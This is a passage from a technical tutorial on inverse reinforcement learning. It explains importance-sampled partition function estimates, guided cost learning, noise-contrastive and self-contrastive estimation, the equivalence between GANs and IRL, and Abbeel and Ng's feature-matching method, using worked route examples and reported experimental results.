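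This is a problem for long trajectories, because the divergence adds up with each step. Suppose the model takes the better of two roads 90% of the time at each junction, while the sampler picks at random. Each junction then adds about 0.37 to the divergence, so e raised to the total is about 1,600 after 20 junctions and about 10¹⁶ after 100.

### A fixed sampler

*Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) estimated the gradient from a fixed sampler. Its model is the trajectory distribution closest to a baseline policy's, among those that match the demonstrations' average features within a margin of error. Each trajectory's probability under the model is its baseline probability times exp(r(τ)), divided by a partition function. Snoswell and colleagues show that, for trajectories of equal length, MaxEnt IRL is the special case in which the baseline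 policy picks actions uniformly at random.

The method needs no model of the environment. A trajectory's probability is the product of two parts, the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for their outcomes. The second part is the same under the model and under the sampler, so it cancels in the importance weight. The learner only has to act, observe what happens and keep track of its own action probabilities. (The cancellation relies on the original formula for random outcomes, so it keeps that formula's fault of treating luck as something a driver can choose.)

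Boularias and colleagues compared their method, relative entropy IRL, with a version of MaxEnt IRL that first learns the environment's dynamics from the same samples, giving each ten demonstrations. On a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, both learned a nearly optimal reward. On a 50-by-50 grid where moves failed 30% of the time, the learned dynamics were so inaccurate that the MaxEnt version never learned the reward for reaching the goal, while relative entropy IRL recovered a reward similar to the true one from only ten random trajectories. In a simulated game of swinging a ball on a string into a cup, policies optimised for the reward learned by relative entropy IRL succeeded every time once it had 1,000 sampled trajectories.

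Random sampling worked on the racetrack partly because the reward had only three features: one for the finish line, one for leaving the track and one that was always on. Almost any trajectory carries some information about the weights on these features. But a neural network reward with thousands of parameters can assign a high reward to behaviour that resembles neither the demonstrations nor the samples, and more samples from the same source may never include that behaviour.

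### Training the sampler

The ideal distribution to sample from when estimating Z is the model's own. If q(τ) = exp(r(τ))/Z, every weight exp(r(τ))/q(τ) equals Z, so a single sample gives Z exactly. In the three-route example, this sampler would take each route a third of the time, and ten samples would miss C less than 2% of the time instead of 35%.

The difficulty is that p_r changes whenever the reward does. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, dealt with this by training the sampler alongside the reward. (A cost is a negative reward.) The reward maximises the estimated log-likelihood of the N demonstrations, given M samples:

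L(r) ≈ (1/N) Σ r(τᵢ) − log [(1/M) Σ exp(r(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ)].

The sampler is a policy that maximises its expected reward plus its entropy:

Σ q(τ) r(τ) − Σ q(τ) log q(τ).

This is the right objective because r(τ) equals log p_r(τ) + log Z, which makes the expression equal to log Z minus the KL divergence of q from p_r. The sampler cannot affect Z, so the objective is highest when q equals p_r and the divergence is zero. Without the entropy term, the sampler would put all its probability on the single highest-reward trajectory, and the samples would include no alternatives.

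Training the sampler is ordinary reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, so the sampler is also the policy being learned. Earlier methods solved the whole planning problem again after every change to the reward. Guided cost learning instead runs the current policy, adds the resulting trajectories to a pool, updates the reward using the whole pool, and then takes one policy improvement step. Since the pool mixes trajectories from many past policies, q in the weights is the average of the probabilities those policies assign to a trajectory. Limiting how far the policy can move in one step keeps it from fitting the poor reward estimates of the early rounds too closely.

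### Why demonstrations join the samples

The estimate can fail on demonstrated behaviour too. Suppose a batch of three samples contains no A, which happens about 6% of the time with the sampler in the table. A's reward then appears only in the first term of L(r), so raising it increases the estimated likelihood without limit. We are again rewarding the demonstrations without normalisation. The danger is greater for a robot, whose samples never repeat a demonstration exactly and may not even resemble one early in training. Finn and colleagues report that this failure happened frequently in practice with small batches.

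Their remedy is to add the demonstrations to the samples. Every demonstrated trajectory then appears in both terms, so raising its reward also raises the estimate of Z. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, write the weights for an equal mixture as

exp(r(τ)) / (½ p̃(τ) + ½ q(τ)),

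where p̃ is a rough estimate of the demonstrations' distribution p. Guided cost learning fits a single Gaussian for this purpose. Another option is to use the current model p_r, and the reward update is then the same as that of a particular kind of discriminator, a classifier that tells demonstrations from samples.

The mixture does nothing for C. Nobody demonstrated C, so only the learner's own behaviour can bring it into the samples.

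### The self-correcting loop

After the unlucky draw in the table, C still has a reward of 0 and a probability of 33% under the model. Its reward drops once C appears in a sample, but the fixed sampler takes C only 10% of the time, so the next ten samples have a 35% chance of missing it again. Retraining the sampler on the new rewards raises its probability of taking C to 33%, which reduces the chance of another miss to about 2%.

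The effect is stronger when the error is larger. Suppose a neural network mistakenly gives C a reward of 5 while A and B stay near zero. The model then gives C a probability of about 99%. A fixed sampler with a one-in-10,000 chance of taking C on each trip would need 10,000 trips on average to take it once. A learner that maximises reward would soon take C on almost every trip, and training on those samples would lower C's reward.

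The main argument for using the learner's own behaviour as negative evidence, instead of a fixed collection of bad examples, is that a learner searching for high reward will also search for trajectories whose reward is mistakenly high. Whoever assembles a fixed collection has to guess these mistakes in advance. A guess may be good enough for a reward with 22 weights. With a neural network, raising the reward of the demonstrations also changes the reward of many other trajectories in ways that are hard to foresee, and each correction can create a new error elsewhere.

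If the learner takes C more often than the model's probability p_r implies, importance weighting gives each sample of C a smaller weight, so the samples' total effect on C's reward still reflects p_r rather than how often the learner currently takes C.

The loop depends on the learner finding the error. Policy search usually changes the current behaviour gradually, so an erroneously high reward can survive training if no series of gradual improvements leads to it. The error may not affect the learner, which never reaches it, but it can affect anyone who later optimises the finished reward with a different policy or from a different starting point.

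### Simulated arms, a dish rack and a cup of almonds

Finn and colleagues first tested guided cost learning on three simulated tasks: steering a point around obstacles, reaching past obstacles with a three-joint arm, and inserting a peg into a hole with a seven-joint arm. The demonstrations came from policies trained on a known reward. The learned rewards were neural networks with roughly 3,000 to 16,000 parameters.

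Finn and colleagues compared guided cost learning with relative entropy IRL and path integral IRL, two sample-based methods with fixed samplers, both extended to neural network rewards. The baselines' samples came either from random exploration or from a controller fitted to the demonstrations. Guided cost learning could generally learn harder tasks. More samples generally did not help the baselines, and Finn and colleagues attributed this to all the samples coming from the same distribution. This finding supports the argument for an adaptive sampler more directly than the final scores do.

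They then used a PR2, a two-armed research robot, for two tasks. People demonstrated each task 20 to 30 times by moving the robot's arm by hand. In the first task, the robot had to place a plate gently in a given slot of a dish rack. Their own hand-written reward for this task led to a cracked plate. In the second, the robot had to pour almonds from one cup into another, which it could locate only through its camera. The dish scores below are success rates, and the pouring scores are the percentage of 15 almonds that landed in the cup, averaged over two cup positions.

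| Task and type of reward | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, new policy trained on the finished reward | Guided cost learning, policy trained along with the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 34% | 84.7% |
| Pouring, simpler quadratic reward | 0% | – | 0% |

The pouring comparison, 84.7% for guided cost learning against 10% for relative entropy IRL, is a little unfair. Relative entropy IRL produces only a reward, and a policy must then be trained on it separately, so the comparable figure for guided cost learning is 34%. The dish task gives cleaner evidence because guided cost learning's final reward was enough by itself to train a policy, while the baseline's reward was useless.

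The gap between 34% and 84.7% shows how much the pouring robot's success depended on training its policy while the reward was still being updated. Finn and colleagues say that on complex tasks the learned reward tends to explain the demonstrations only locally. In such cases they suggest keeping the policy and discarding the reward, which is fine for imitation but defeats IRL's purpose of recovering a reward.

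Training the reward networks also relied on two penalties in addition to the likelihood. One discouraged abrupt changes in reward along a trajectory, and the other encouraged the reward to rise steadily during a demonstration. Without the first, the simulated peg never went into the hole, so the results can't be attributed to the samples alone.

In a smaller experiment, Finn and colleagues tested the estimator itself by generating 40 demonstrations from known distributions of a moving point and checking whether the method recovered them. The full method came close to both the mean and the spread. Dropping the importance weights, as some earlier work had recommended, gave a similar mean but far too much spread. Dropping the entropy term gave no spread at all.

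### What newer methods do

Much of the work of 2025 and 2026 still leaves the weights out, for a better reason. If the learner's distribution is p_r, all the weights are equal, and the gradient is the demonstrations' average minus the learner's average. The 2025 paper *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* sets this up as two nested problems. The outer problem fits the reward by maximum likelihood, and the inner problem defines the policy as the best response to that reward, with an entropy bonus.

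Solving the inner problem fully at every step is slow. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of methods that alternate one round of policy improvement with one reward update. The learner's policy then lags slightly behind the reward, so unless weights correct for the lag, the negative evidence falls on slightly the wrong behaviour. Small reward steps keep the lag small. Weighting gives an estimate that is right on average but can vary widely, while a plain average is steadier but somewhat biased.

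Chen and colleagues limit how far each update can move the reward. They prove that the likelihood of the demonstrations then rises at every step, provided the policy is exactly optimal for the current reward. Their practical algorithm only approximates this condition. In tests on simulated robots and recorded animal behaviour, it matched or beat the best existing methods and trained more stably. The alternating scheme is also used outside robotics. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, uses sampled feature averages and alternating updates to infer the goals of payment fraudsters.

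Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, narrow the possible rewards so that they don't have to estimate Z. They assume that every demonstrator is trying to reach some goal state, so inferring the reward means inferring the goal. An agent practises reaching goals it chooses, and a network learns to infer the goal from a trajectory. Z still matters in principle, because each goal has its own Z. If almost any behaviour would earn a high reward for a given goal, a demonstration that earns one is weak evidence for that goal. Wantlin and colleagues prove that an earlier method, which ignores this, systematically misidentifies what the demonstrator is doing.

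*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the importance weights when applying guided cost learning's estimator to language models. A trajectory is a written solution to a mathematics or coding problem, and each token (a word or part of a word) is an action. The demonstrations are solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, four for each of 7,000 problems per subject, and the learner is a model with three or four billion parameters. With such long trajectories, the weights can be very uneven. Two solutions with equal rewards whose log probabilities differ by 10 get weights that differ by a factor of about 22,000, so one sample can supply nearly all the negative evidence. Even so, keeping the weights worked better on every mathematics test than dropping them and updating the policy more often.

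Training on both the learned reward and a check of the final answer raised the smaller model's average mathematics score to 33.5%, compared with 31.7% for training on the check alone. In coding, the scores were 27.7% and 24.1%. But because training was unstable at first, Wu and colleagues also used the check to sort the learner's solutions, adding the correct ones to the demonstrations and keeping only the failures as negative samples. Without this sorting, the mathematics score fell back to 31.7%, the same as with the check alone. In that test, at least, the learned reward improved on the check only when explicit labels had first removed the correct solutions from the negative evidence.

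## The classification view: demonstrations against labelled noise

The methods in the previous section estimate Z and insert the estimate into the likelihood. Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) reaches the same reward by training a classifier to distinguish the demonstrations from trajectories drawn from a known source, called the noise. The label "noise" records only where a trajectory came from, so it is correct for a noise trip along the ring road even though that trip is exactly as good as a demonstration along the same road.

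Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010) introduced the method in *Noise-contrastive estimation* and developed the theory in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (2012). They wanted to model photographs. They could score any single image but, as with trajectories in MaxEnt IRL, could not sum the exponentiated scores over all possible images.

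### A classifier with the reward inside

Suppose we mix equal numbers of demonstrations, which follow the distribution p, and noise trajectories, which follow q. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a trajectory τ from this mixture is a demonstration is p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ)). We know q because we chose it, but we don't know p. NCE puts the model exp(r(τ) − c) in its place, where c is a number that stands in for log Z. The classifier's output is then

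D(τ) = exp(r(τ) − c) / (exp(r(τ) − c) + q(τ)) = σ(r(τ) − c − log q(τ)).

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The expression inside it is the log-ratio between the model and the noise. Training is ordinary logistic regression, which adjusts r and c to maximise the average log probability of the correct labels:

J = Σ p(τ) log D(τ) + Σ q(τ) log(1 − D(τ)).

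The classifier's only adjustable parts are r and c, so it can improve only by improving them. In the earlier example, 80% of the demonstrations are on route A, 20% on B and none on C. If the noise is spread equally over the three routes, the best classifier gives a trip on A a probability of 0.71 of being a demonstration and a trip on B a probability of 0.38. The corresponding log-ratios are 0.88 and −0.51. Adding log q, which is −1.10 for every route, gives −0.22 and −1.61, the logarithms of 0.8 and 0.2. The two rewards differ by 1.39, as they do under maximum likelihood. The classifier rates a trip on B as more likely to be noise than a demonstration, but B still gets the right reward relative to A because the formula accounts for how often B appears in the noise.

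To see where the negative evidence comes from, we need the gradient. Raising r(τ) changes log D(τ) at the rate 1 − D(τ) and log(1 − D(τ)) at the rate −D(τ), so

∇J = Σ p(τ) (1 − D(τ)) f(τ) − Σ q(τ) D(τ) f(τ),

with f as in the likelihood gradient. Demonstrations raise the reward, most of all those that the classifier takes for noise. Noise trajectories lower it, most of all those that the classifier takes for demonstrations. A noise trajectory that looks nothing like a demonstration contributes almost nothing.

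*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* rearranges the same gradient into

∇J = Σ p(τ) f(τ) − Σ (p(τ) + q(τ)) D(τ) f(τ).

The first term is an average over the demonstrations, as in the likelihood gradient. The second is an average over the demonstrations and noise together, weighted by the classifier's output. Once the model is right, this weighted mixture has exactly the model's distribution. Until then, it approximates that distribution, with an accuracy that depends on the noise.

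### Why maximum likelihood can't learn Z this way

In the likelihood, Z depends on the reward, so changing the reward changes Z. NCE removes this dependence by learning c as a separate parameter, just as it learns the weight on left turns.

Maximum likelihood cannot treat c as a free parameter. It would maximise the average of r(τ) − c over the demonstrations, and it could increase this without limit by lowering c, since nothing would force the "probabilities" to sum to one. In NCE, lowering c raises the classifier's probability that a trajectory is a demonstration, but it does so for the noise samples as well, which the second term of J penalises.

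With all three rewards at zero and uniform noise, the figures are as follows.

| Value of c | Average log-likelihood if c is free | NCE objective J |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 (the true log Z) | −1.10 | −1.39 |
| 0 | 0 | −1.67 |
| −5 | 5 | −6.10 |

J is highest at the true value, while the other objective only improves as c falls.

However, c has to equal log Z only at the end of training. Gutmann and Hyvärinen state that they aim to normalise the model only at its final parameters. Suppose the rewards are still zero but the noise distribution gives the three routes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The best value of exp(c) is then about 2.14 instead of Z = 3, even with unlimited samples, because the demonstrations do not yet follow the model.

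When they do follow it, the estimate has a long history in statistics and physics. Martino (2026), in *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling*, shows that for a fixed model and equal numbers of samples, NCE's estimate of Z solves

Z = [average over noise of exp(r)/(exp(r) + Zq)] / [average over demonstrations of q/(exp(r) + Zq)].

Since Z is on both sides of the equation, one starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the value stops changing. Statisticians call this optimal bridge sampling. Bennett's acceptance ratio, a method for comparing the free energies of two physical states, is one example.

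Unlike importance sampling, bridge sampling also uses the demonstrations to estimate Z. In the small town, the exponentiated rewards were 7, 2 and 1, so Z is 10, and the ten demonstrated trips split seven, two and one. Suppose the noise is uniform and ten noise trips split five, three and two. Importance sampling, which uses only the noise trips, estimates Z as 12.9. Bridge sampling gives 11.7, which is closer to the true value.

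A second version of NCE does without c. It hides one demonstration τ₀ among K noise trajectories, and the model has to pick it out. The model's probability of doing so is

[exp(r(τ₀)) / q(τ₀)] / Σ [exp(r(τₖ)) / q(τₖ)], summed over all K + 1 trajectories.

In this version, classification and likelihood are nearly the same calculation. The gradient is the demonstration's features minus an importance-weighted average of the samples' features, as in the previous section, except that the demonstration is always among the samples. Any constant added to the reward cancels. The formula also resembles Smith and Eisner's, but its contrast set is drawn at random and weighted to correct for how it was drawn.

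*IR³* (2026) uses this classification view to infer the reward that a language model learned to pursue when developers trained it on human feedback. The reward network has to pick out the trained model's response from a set that also contains K responses by a baseline model. Because the baseline responses serve as the noise, the reward measures only how the trained model differs from the baseline, and behaviour that the two models share gets no reward.

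### What the theorems guarantee

Gutmann and Hyvärinen first consider an ideal case, with unlimited samples and a function r(τ) − c that can take any value at every trajectory. J then has its maximum where this function equals log p(τ), and has no other maxima or minima if q(τ) is above zero wherever p(τ) is. The probabilities add up to one at this maximum, so no separate constraint is needed.

The condition on the noise is easy to meet, but estimation fails when it is violated. If the data lie on the positive half of a line and the noise on the negative half, the classifier can separate them perfectly without learning anything about how the data are distributed. In the route example, if the noise never takes A, every trip on A is a demonstration, and J keeps improving as A's reward rises without limit. Guided cost learning failed in the same way when its batches contained nothing like the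 demonstrations.

The second theorem covers a model with finitely many parameters, estimated from a finite sample. It assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces p exactly and that the condition on the noise holds. It also needs two technical conditions that have counterparts in maximum likelihood: the sample version of J must converge uniformly to its large-sample limit, and the data must determine every parameter. The NCE estimates of the reward parameters and c then converge to the correct values as the sample grows.

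The condition on the noise concerns the places where the demonstrations are, whereas negative evidence concerns the places where they aren't. Suppose the noise takes only A and B. It meets the condition, since no demonstration takes C, and NCE learns the right odds between A and B. But C appears in neither class, so J doesn't depend on C's reward, which can stay at any value, including one above A's. (The second theorem doesn't rule this out, because a separate reward for C is a parameter that the data don't pin down.)

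This gap matters little for estimating the data's density near observed points, but it matters a lot in IRL, where a policy will later be trained to maximize the learned reward. IRL therefore needs a stronger condition, coverage, which requires the contrasting samples to reach every region where the reward has to be right. Shared features can relax this requirement, since a weight learned on B may also lower C's reward.

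### How much noise, and how similar

Let ν be the number of noise samples per demonstration. As ν grows, the estimation error depends less on the choice of noise distribution, and in the limit it doesn't depend on it at all. For models that are already normalised, the limiting error is that of maximum likelihood. If the noise has the same distribution as the data, the variance for these models is 1 + 1/ν times the variance under maximum likelihood, so it is double with one noise sample per demonstration and 10% higher with ten.

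Gutmann and Hyvärinen tested the theory on artificial data with known parameters. In a model that mixes four independent signals, going from one noise sample per data point to ten cut the squared error in the mixing weights by 53%. Going from ten to a hundred cut it by only a further 18%. They also calculated that having to learn the normaliser barely increased the error in the mixing weights. The amount of noise needed grew in proportion to the dimension of the data, not exponentially. In tests with up to 80 dimensions, using 0.5 to 1 noise samples per dimension for each data point gave errors about two to four times those of maximum likelihood on a normalised model.

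These tests used Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the data. Noise that differs more from the data is less useful, because a classifier can then succeed without learning much about the data. In the previous section's example of 20 junctions, the demonstrator takes the better road 90% of the time, while noise trips take roads at random. Once the classifier has learned this, it gives a typical demonstration a probability of about 0.9994 of being a demonstration, and a typical noise trip about 0.00004. The demonstration's weight in the gradient is 1 − D, or about 0.0006, so any finer preference in the demonstrations has almost no effect on the reward. Under the theorem, the estimate still converges to the right answer, but the number of samples needed can be impractically large.

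Gutmann and Hyvärinen advise choosing noise that is easy to sample, has a known density and resembles the data in some respect, and then using as much of it as the computer can handle. *"Noisier" Noise Contrastive Estimation is (Almost) Maximum Likelihood* (2024) instead gives the noise term extra weight in the objective, and shows that under mild conditions the gradient approaches that of maximum likelihood as the weight grows.

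### A frozen copy of the model as noise

Gutmann and Hyvärinen also suggested fitting a preliminary model and using it as the noise for a better one. In *On Distinguishability Criteria for Estimating Generative Models*, Goodfellow (2014) took this to its limit by copying the model after every training step and using the copy as the noise for the next one. He called this self-contrastive estimation. A three-step derivation connects it to MaxEnt IRL.

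At the start of a training step, the noise distribution q is the model p_r. The log-ratio r(τ) − c − log q(τ) is therefore zero, and the classifier outputs one half, for every trajectory.

The copy is frozen, so q stays fixed when the reward changes. If q changed with the reward, the classifier would output one half whatever the reward was, and the gradient would be zero.

Putting D = ½ into the gradient of J gives

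∇J = ½ Σ p(τ) f(τ) − ½ Σ p_r(τ) f(τ).

This is half the demonstrations' average minus half the model's average, which is exactly half the MaxEnt IRL gradient. With all rewards at zero, the result for the three routes is as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the share of the demonstrations | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Half the share of the noise | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Classifier's gradient | +0.23 | −0.07 | −0.17 |
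| MaxEnt IRL gradient | +0.47 | −0.13 | −0.33 |

Doubling the step size removes the difference, and using more noise shrinks it. With ν noise samples per demonstration, the classifier outputs 1/(1 + ν) and its gradient is ν/(1 + ν) times the likelihood gradient, or about 91% of it when ν = 10.

So even a classifier that can do no better than chance gives the full direction for learning. B and C lose reward for the same reasons as in the likelihood view.

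In his published derivation, Goodfellow instead assumes that the model is normalised for every setting of its parameters. The noise term then averages to zero, because it reduces to the derivative of the model's total probability, which is always one. This leaves half the average of ∇ log p_r over the demonstrations. That gradient already contains −∇ log Z, so all the negative evidence still comes from the partition function, which must still be computed. In the version above, the reward is unnormalised and c is a separate parameter, so the negative evidence comes from the noise samples.

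That version doesn't require knowing Z, because the same constant c appears in the model and in its copy and so cancels in the log-ratio. The difficult computation is now sampling trajectories from p_r, which requires solving a planning problem or training a policy.

### Guided cost learning as a discriminator

Guided cost learning trains such a policy alongside the reward, so it resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains a discriminator network to classify samples, such as images, as real or generated, and a generator network to produce samples that the discriminator misclassifies. In a 2016 paper on the connection between GANs and inverse reinforcement learning, Finn and colleagues proved that guided cost learning is equivalent to a GAN with one change to the discriminator.

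They start from the best possible discriminator for a fixed generator, p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ)). An ordinary discriminator is a neural network that learns this whole ratio. But if the generator is a policy, we can compute q(τ) from its action probabilities, and only p(τ) remains to be learned. Finn and colleagues put the MaxEnt model in its place:

D(τ) = [exp(r(τ))/Z] / [exp(r(τ))/Z + q(τ)].

This discriminator is the NCE classifier with the learner as the noise distribution. In code, it differs from an ordinary discriminator by subtracting log q(τ) before the final logistic function, whose bias then represents −log Z. The environment's probabilities cancel, as they did in the importance weights. D is optimal when exp(r(τ))/Z equals p(τ), whatever q is, so the best r no longer depends on the learner. An ordinary discriminator must learn a ratio that changes whenever the generator does, so Finn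 and colleagues expected their version to train more stably.

The proof has three parts. The first concerns Z. Setting the derivative of the discriminator's loss with respect to Z to zero gives

Z = average of exp(r(τ)) / (½ exp(r(τ))/Z + ½ q(τ)),

taken over an equal mixture of demonstrations and learner samples. This is guided cost learning's importance-sampling estimate from the previous section, with the current model standing in for p̃, the rough estimate of the demonstrations' distribution.

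Second, with Z at this value, the discriminator's gradient with respect to the reward equals the gradient of guided cost learning's estimated likelihood, provided the importance weights are held fixed during differentiation. This is reasonable because the weights describe how the samples were drawn, which a later change to the reward doesn't alter.

The third part concerns the learner. Researchers use two common losses for a GAN's generator. One is the average of log(1 − D) over the generated samples, and the other is the average of −log D. Finn and colleagues add them together, and nearly everything cancels:

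Σ q(τ) [log(1 − D(τ)) − log D(τ)] = Σ q(τ) [log q(τ) − r(τ)] + log Z.

Z is part of the discriminator, so the learner cannot affect it. Minimising this loss therefore means maximising expected reward plus entropy, which is the objective guided cost learning uses for its sampler. Training a policy to imitate the demonstrator in this way is reinforcement learning on the current reward with an entropy bonus. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) derives the same result for discriminators that classify single steps.

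The second part is easy to overinterpret because it equates the discriminator's gradient with that of an estimate, which is exact only if its weights are exact. The three routes illustrate the difference between the estimate and the exact value, again with all rewards at zero and unlimited samples.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator, learner takes the routes with probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | +0.19 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
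| Discriminator, learner matches the model | +0.23 | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| Exact likelihood gradient | +0.47 | −0.13 | −0.33 |

When the learner matches the model, the discriminator gives half the likelihood gradient, just as in self-contrastive estimation. The gradient is halved because the demonstrations also make up half of the sample mixture, where they cancel half of their own upward push. When the learner doesn't match the model, the pushes are no longer in proportion. C gets only a quarter of the negative evidence that the likelihood would give it, partly because the learner seldom goes there and partly because the weights are wrong. The weights assume that the demonstrations follow the current model, which would spread them evenly over the routes, but 80% of them take A. With an accurate separate estimate of p in the weights, as originally intended in guided cost learning, the gradient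 would be exact on average.

The lecture note states this requirement explicitly. It derives equal gradients under a "sampler-consistency approximation", in which the real mixture of demonstrations and learner samples has the density used in the discriminator. The approximation doesn't hold early in training, but it should come to hold as the learner moves towards the model and the model towards the demonstrations.

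### Where the equivalence stops

NCE, maximum likelihood and GANs can all use the same classification objective. They differ in where the noise comes from and which part of the system is the model.

| Method | Source of the noise | What the classifier learns | What training produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCE | A fixed, known distribution | r and c | A reward and its normaliser |
| Self-contrastive estimation | A fresh copy of the model at every step | r | The reward that maximum likelihood finds |
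| Ordinary GAN | A generator trained against the classifier | The ratio p/q | A generator |
| Finn and colleagues' discriminator | A policy trained against the classifier | r and Z | A reward and a policy |

The equivalence with guided cost learning requires the learner's density. Policies usually provide it, as do language models, which assign a probability to every token. A typical image generator does not, because it turns random numbers into a picture whose probability is hard to compute. Without that density, the discriminator has to learn the log-ratio log p − log q as a whole, and this ratio approaches zero everywhere as the generator improves. If training succeeds completely, the discriminator outputs one half for every sample and no longer contains any preference. On routes A and B, a perfect ordinary discriminator would end with a log-ratio of 0 for both, while Finn and colleagues'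 version would end with rewards 1.39 apart. This is why GAIL, an imitation method with an ordinary discriminator, keeps only the policy.

The special discriminator is still used, mostly for single steps. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that training it on whole trajectories gives estimates with high variance, which led to step-by-step versions such as AIRL. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) uses a step-by-step version to model people who plan further ahead in some situations than in others. Its q is an equal mixture of policies with different planning depths.

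The two methods also have different objectives, even though their gradients are equal. Maximum likelihood optimizes a single function, whose value shows how well the model fits. Self-contrastive estimation builds a new objective at every step, and Goodfellow points out that each one starts at −2 log 2, because the model can't be distinguished from its own copy. That value therefore can't show whether the reward is good or useless. *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) adds that the gradients are equal only on average. With a finite sample, the classifier's gradient can vary more, so the two methods may not be equally efficient.

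The equivalence also does not carry NCE's convergence guarantees over to GANs. With fixed noise, NCE maximises a single smooth function that cannot exceed zero, so training at least reaches a point where the gradient is zero. In a GAN, each network's update changes the other's objective, so training may cycle without converging. Goodfellow noted in 2014 that the existing theory ruled this out only in an idealised case where training adjusts the distributions directly rather than through a neural network's parameters.

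NCE and GANs differ most in which network is the model: NCE learns a density inside the classifier, while a GAN learns a sampler. Goodfellow proved that no choice of discriminator can make the standard GAN objective train this sampler by maximum likelihood. Each method in effect rewards the generator for every sample according to the ratio p/q, which can be computed from a perfect discriminator. The rewards differ as follows.

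| Training objective for the sampler | p/q = 0.01 | p/q = 1 | p/q = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood pays p/q | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| The original GAN pays log(1 + p/q) | 0.01 | 0.69 | 4.62 |
| Finn and colleagues' version pays log(p/q) | −4.61 | 0 | 4.61 |

Almost all samples from an untrained sampler fall in the left-hand column. Maximum likelihood barely distinguishes bad samples from terrible ones there, and a rare sample from the right-hand column dominates the estimate. The original GAN avoids the second problem but not the first. The log-ratio separates bad samples from terrible ones as clearly as good ones from excellent ones, so a learner still far from the demonstrations gets useful feedback.

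In their version, Finn and colleagues fit the reward by maximum likelihood but train the policy on the log-ratio. They argue that this is worthwhile even when the policy's density is available and one could fit the policy directly to the demonstrations by maximum likelihood (behavioural cloning). Suppose half the demonstrations steer a robot round the left of a post and half round the right, and the policy is too simple to represent both. Maximum likelihood makes it cover both, so it aims for the middle and hits the post. A policy trained on the log-ratio is penalised heavily for trajectories to which the reward model assigns low probability, so it picks one side. The reward still has to be flexible enough to represent both sides, but a flexible scoring function is usually easier to design than an equally flexible policy.

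None of this proves that self-generated noise is the best noise. Goodfellow's case for it was that simple fixed noise is too easy to recognise, so models trained against it often underfit badly. *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen, 2022) shows that the noise giving the most accurate estimate for a fixed total number of samples need not be indistinguishable from the data. To estimate the variance of a Gaussian centred on zero from equal numbers of data and noise samples, the best Gaussian noise has 3.84 times the variance of the data. With no restriction on its shape, the best noise concentrates where data are common and where their density changes most as the parameter changes. An equal split between data and noise is generally not optimal either. These results cover normalised models, very large samples and mostly a single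 parameter, and the ideal noise depends on the distribution being learned. According to the 2023 paper on optimising the noise, noise that imitates the data is still probably at or near the optimum in practice. These optimality results concern precision once the model is nearly right. In IRL, the stronger reason for using the learner's own trajectories is coverage, which the previous section's self-correcting loop helps to provide.

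## The matching view: a game that ends when behaviour is alike

When training succeeds, the learner drives like the demonstrator, and its latest trips are as good as the recorded ones. The classifier still labels these trips as noise, and the likelihood gradient still subtracts them. On the matching view, this shows that the learner's samples were never negative examples. Training changes the learner until its statistics match the demonstrator's. The samples carry a minus sign because the gradient is the difference between the two sets of statistics, and the reward is only the Lagrange multiplier that enforces the match.

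### Matching a list of averages

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on this idea four years before MaxEnt IRL. Like MaxEnt IRL, it starts from the result that a learner with the demonstrator's average features earns the same average reward. An approximate match also works. If the absolute values of the true reward weights sum to at most one, a learner whose feature averages are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's earns an expected reward within ε of the demonstrator's.

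The algorithm starts from a random policy and repeats two steps. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, then trains a new policy to maximise the reward with those weights. It stops once the margin is at most ε. Some random mixture of the policies, with one policy picked before each trip, then matches the demonstrator's feature averages to within ε. The number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

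Abbeel and Ng point out that finding the weights is the same as training a support vector machine, a standard classifier, with the demonstrator's averages labelled +1 and those of each earlier policy labelled −1. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the whole algorithm this way, with one part learning to tell the demonstrator from all earlier policies and the other searching for a policy that the first part can't distinguish from the demonstrator. The −1 label marks a policy as an earlier attempt and doesn't measure its quality. Abbeel and Ng stress that the learned weights need not be the true ones, because their guarantee depends only on matching the demonstrator's averages.

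The sign of a feature's weight shows whether the learner has to increase or reduce that feature to match the recorded behaviour. Suppose the recorded taxi trips average 0.2 km of narrow lane. If the first policy averages 0.5 km, the weight on lanes is negative. If it avoids lanes altogether, the weight is positive, even if the drivers dislike lanes and use them only when they have to.

Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a driving simulator with five styles of driving, each demonstrated for two minutes. For a "nice" driver who avoided other cars, the learned weight on collisions was −0.077. For a "nasty" driver who tried to hit as many cars as possible, it was +0.234, so careful driving earned less reward. The nasty demonstrator spent 11.7% of the time in collisions, and the learner 13.3%.

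### Matching every visit

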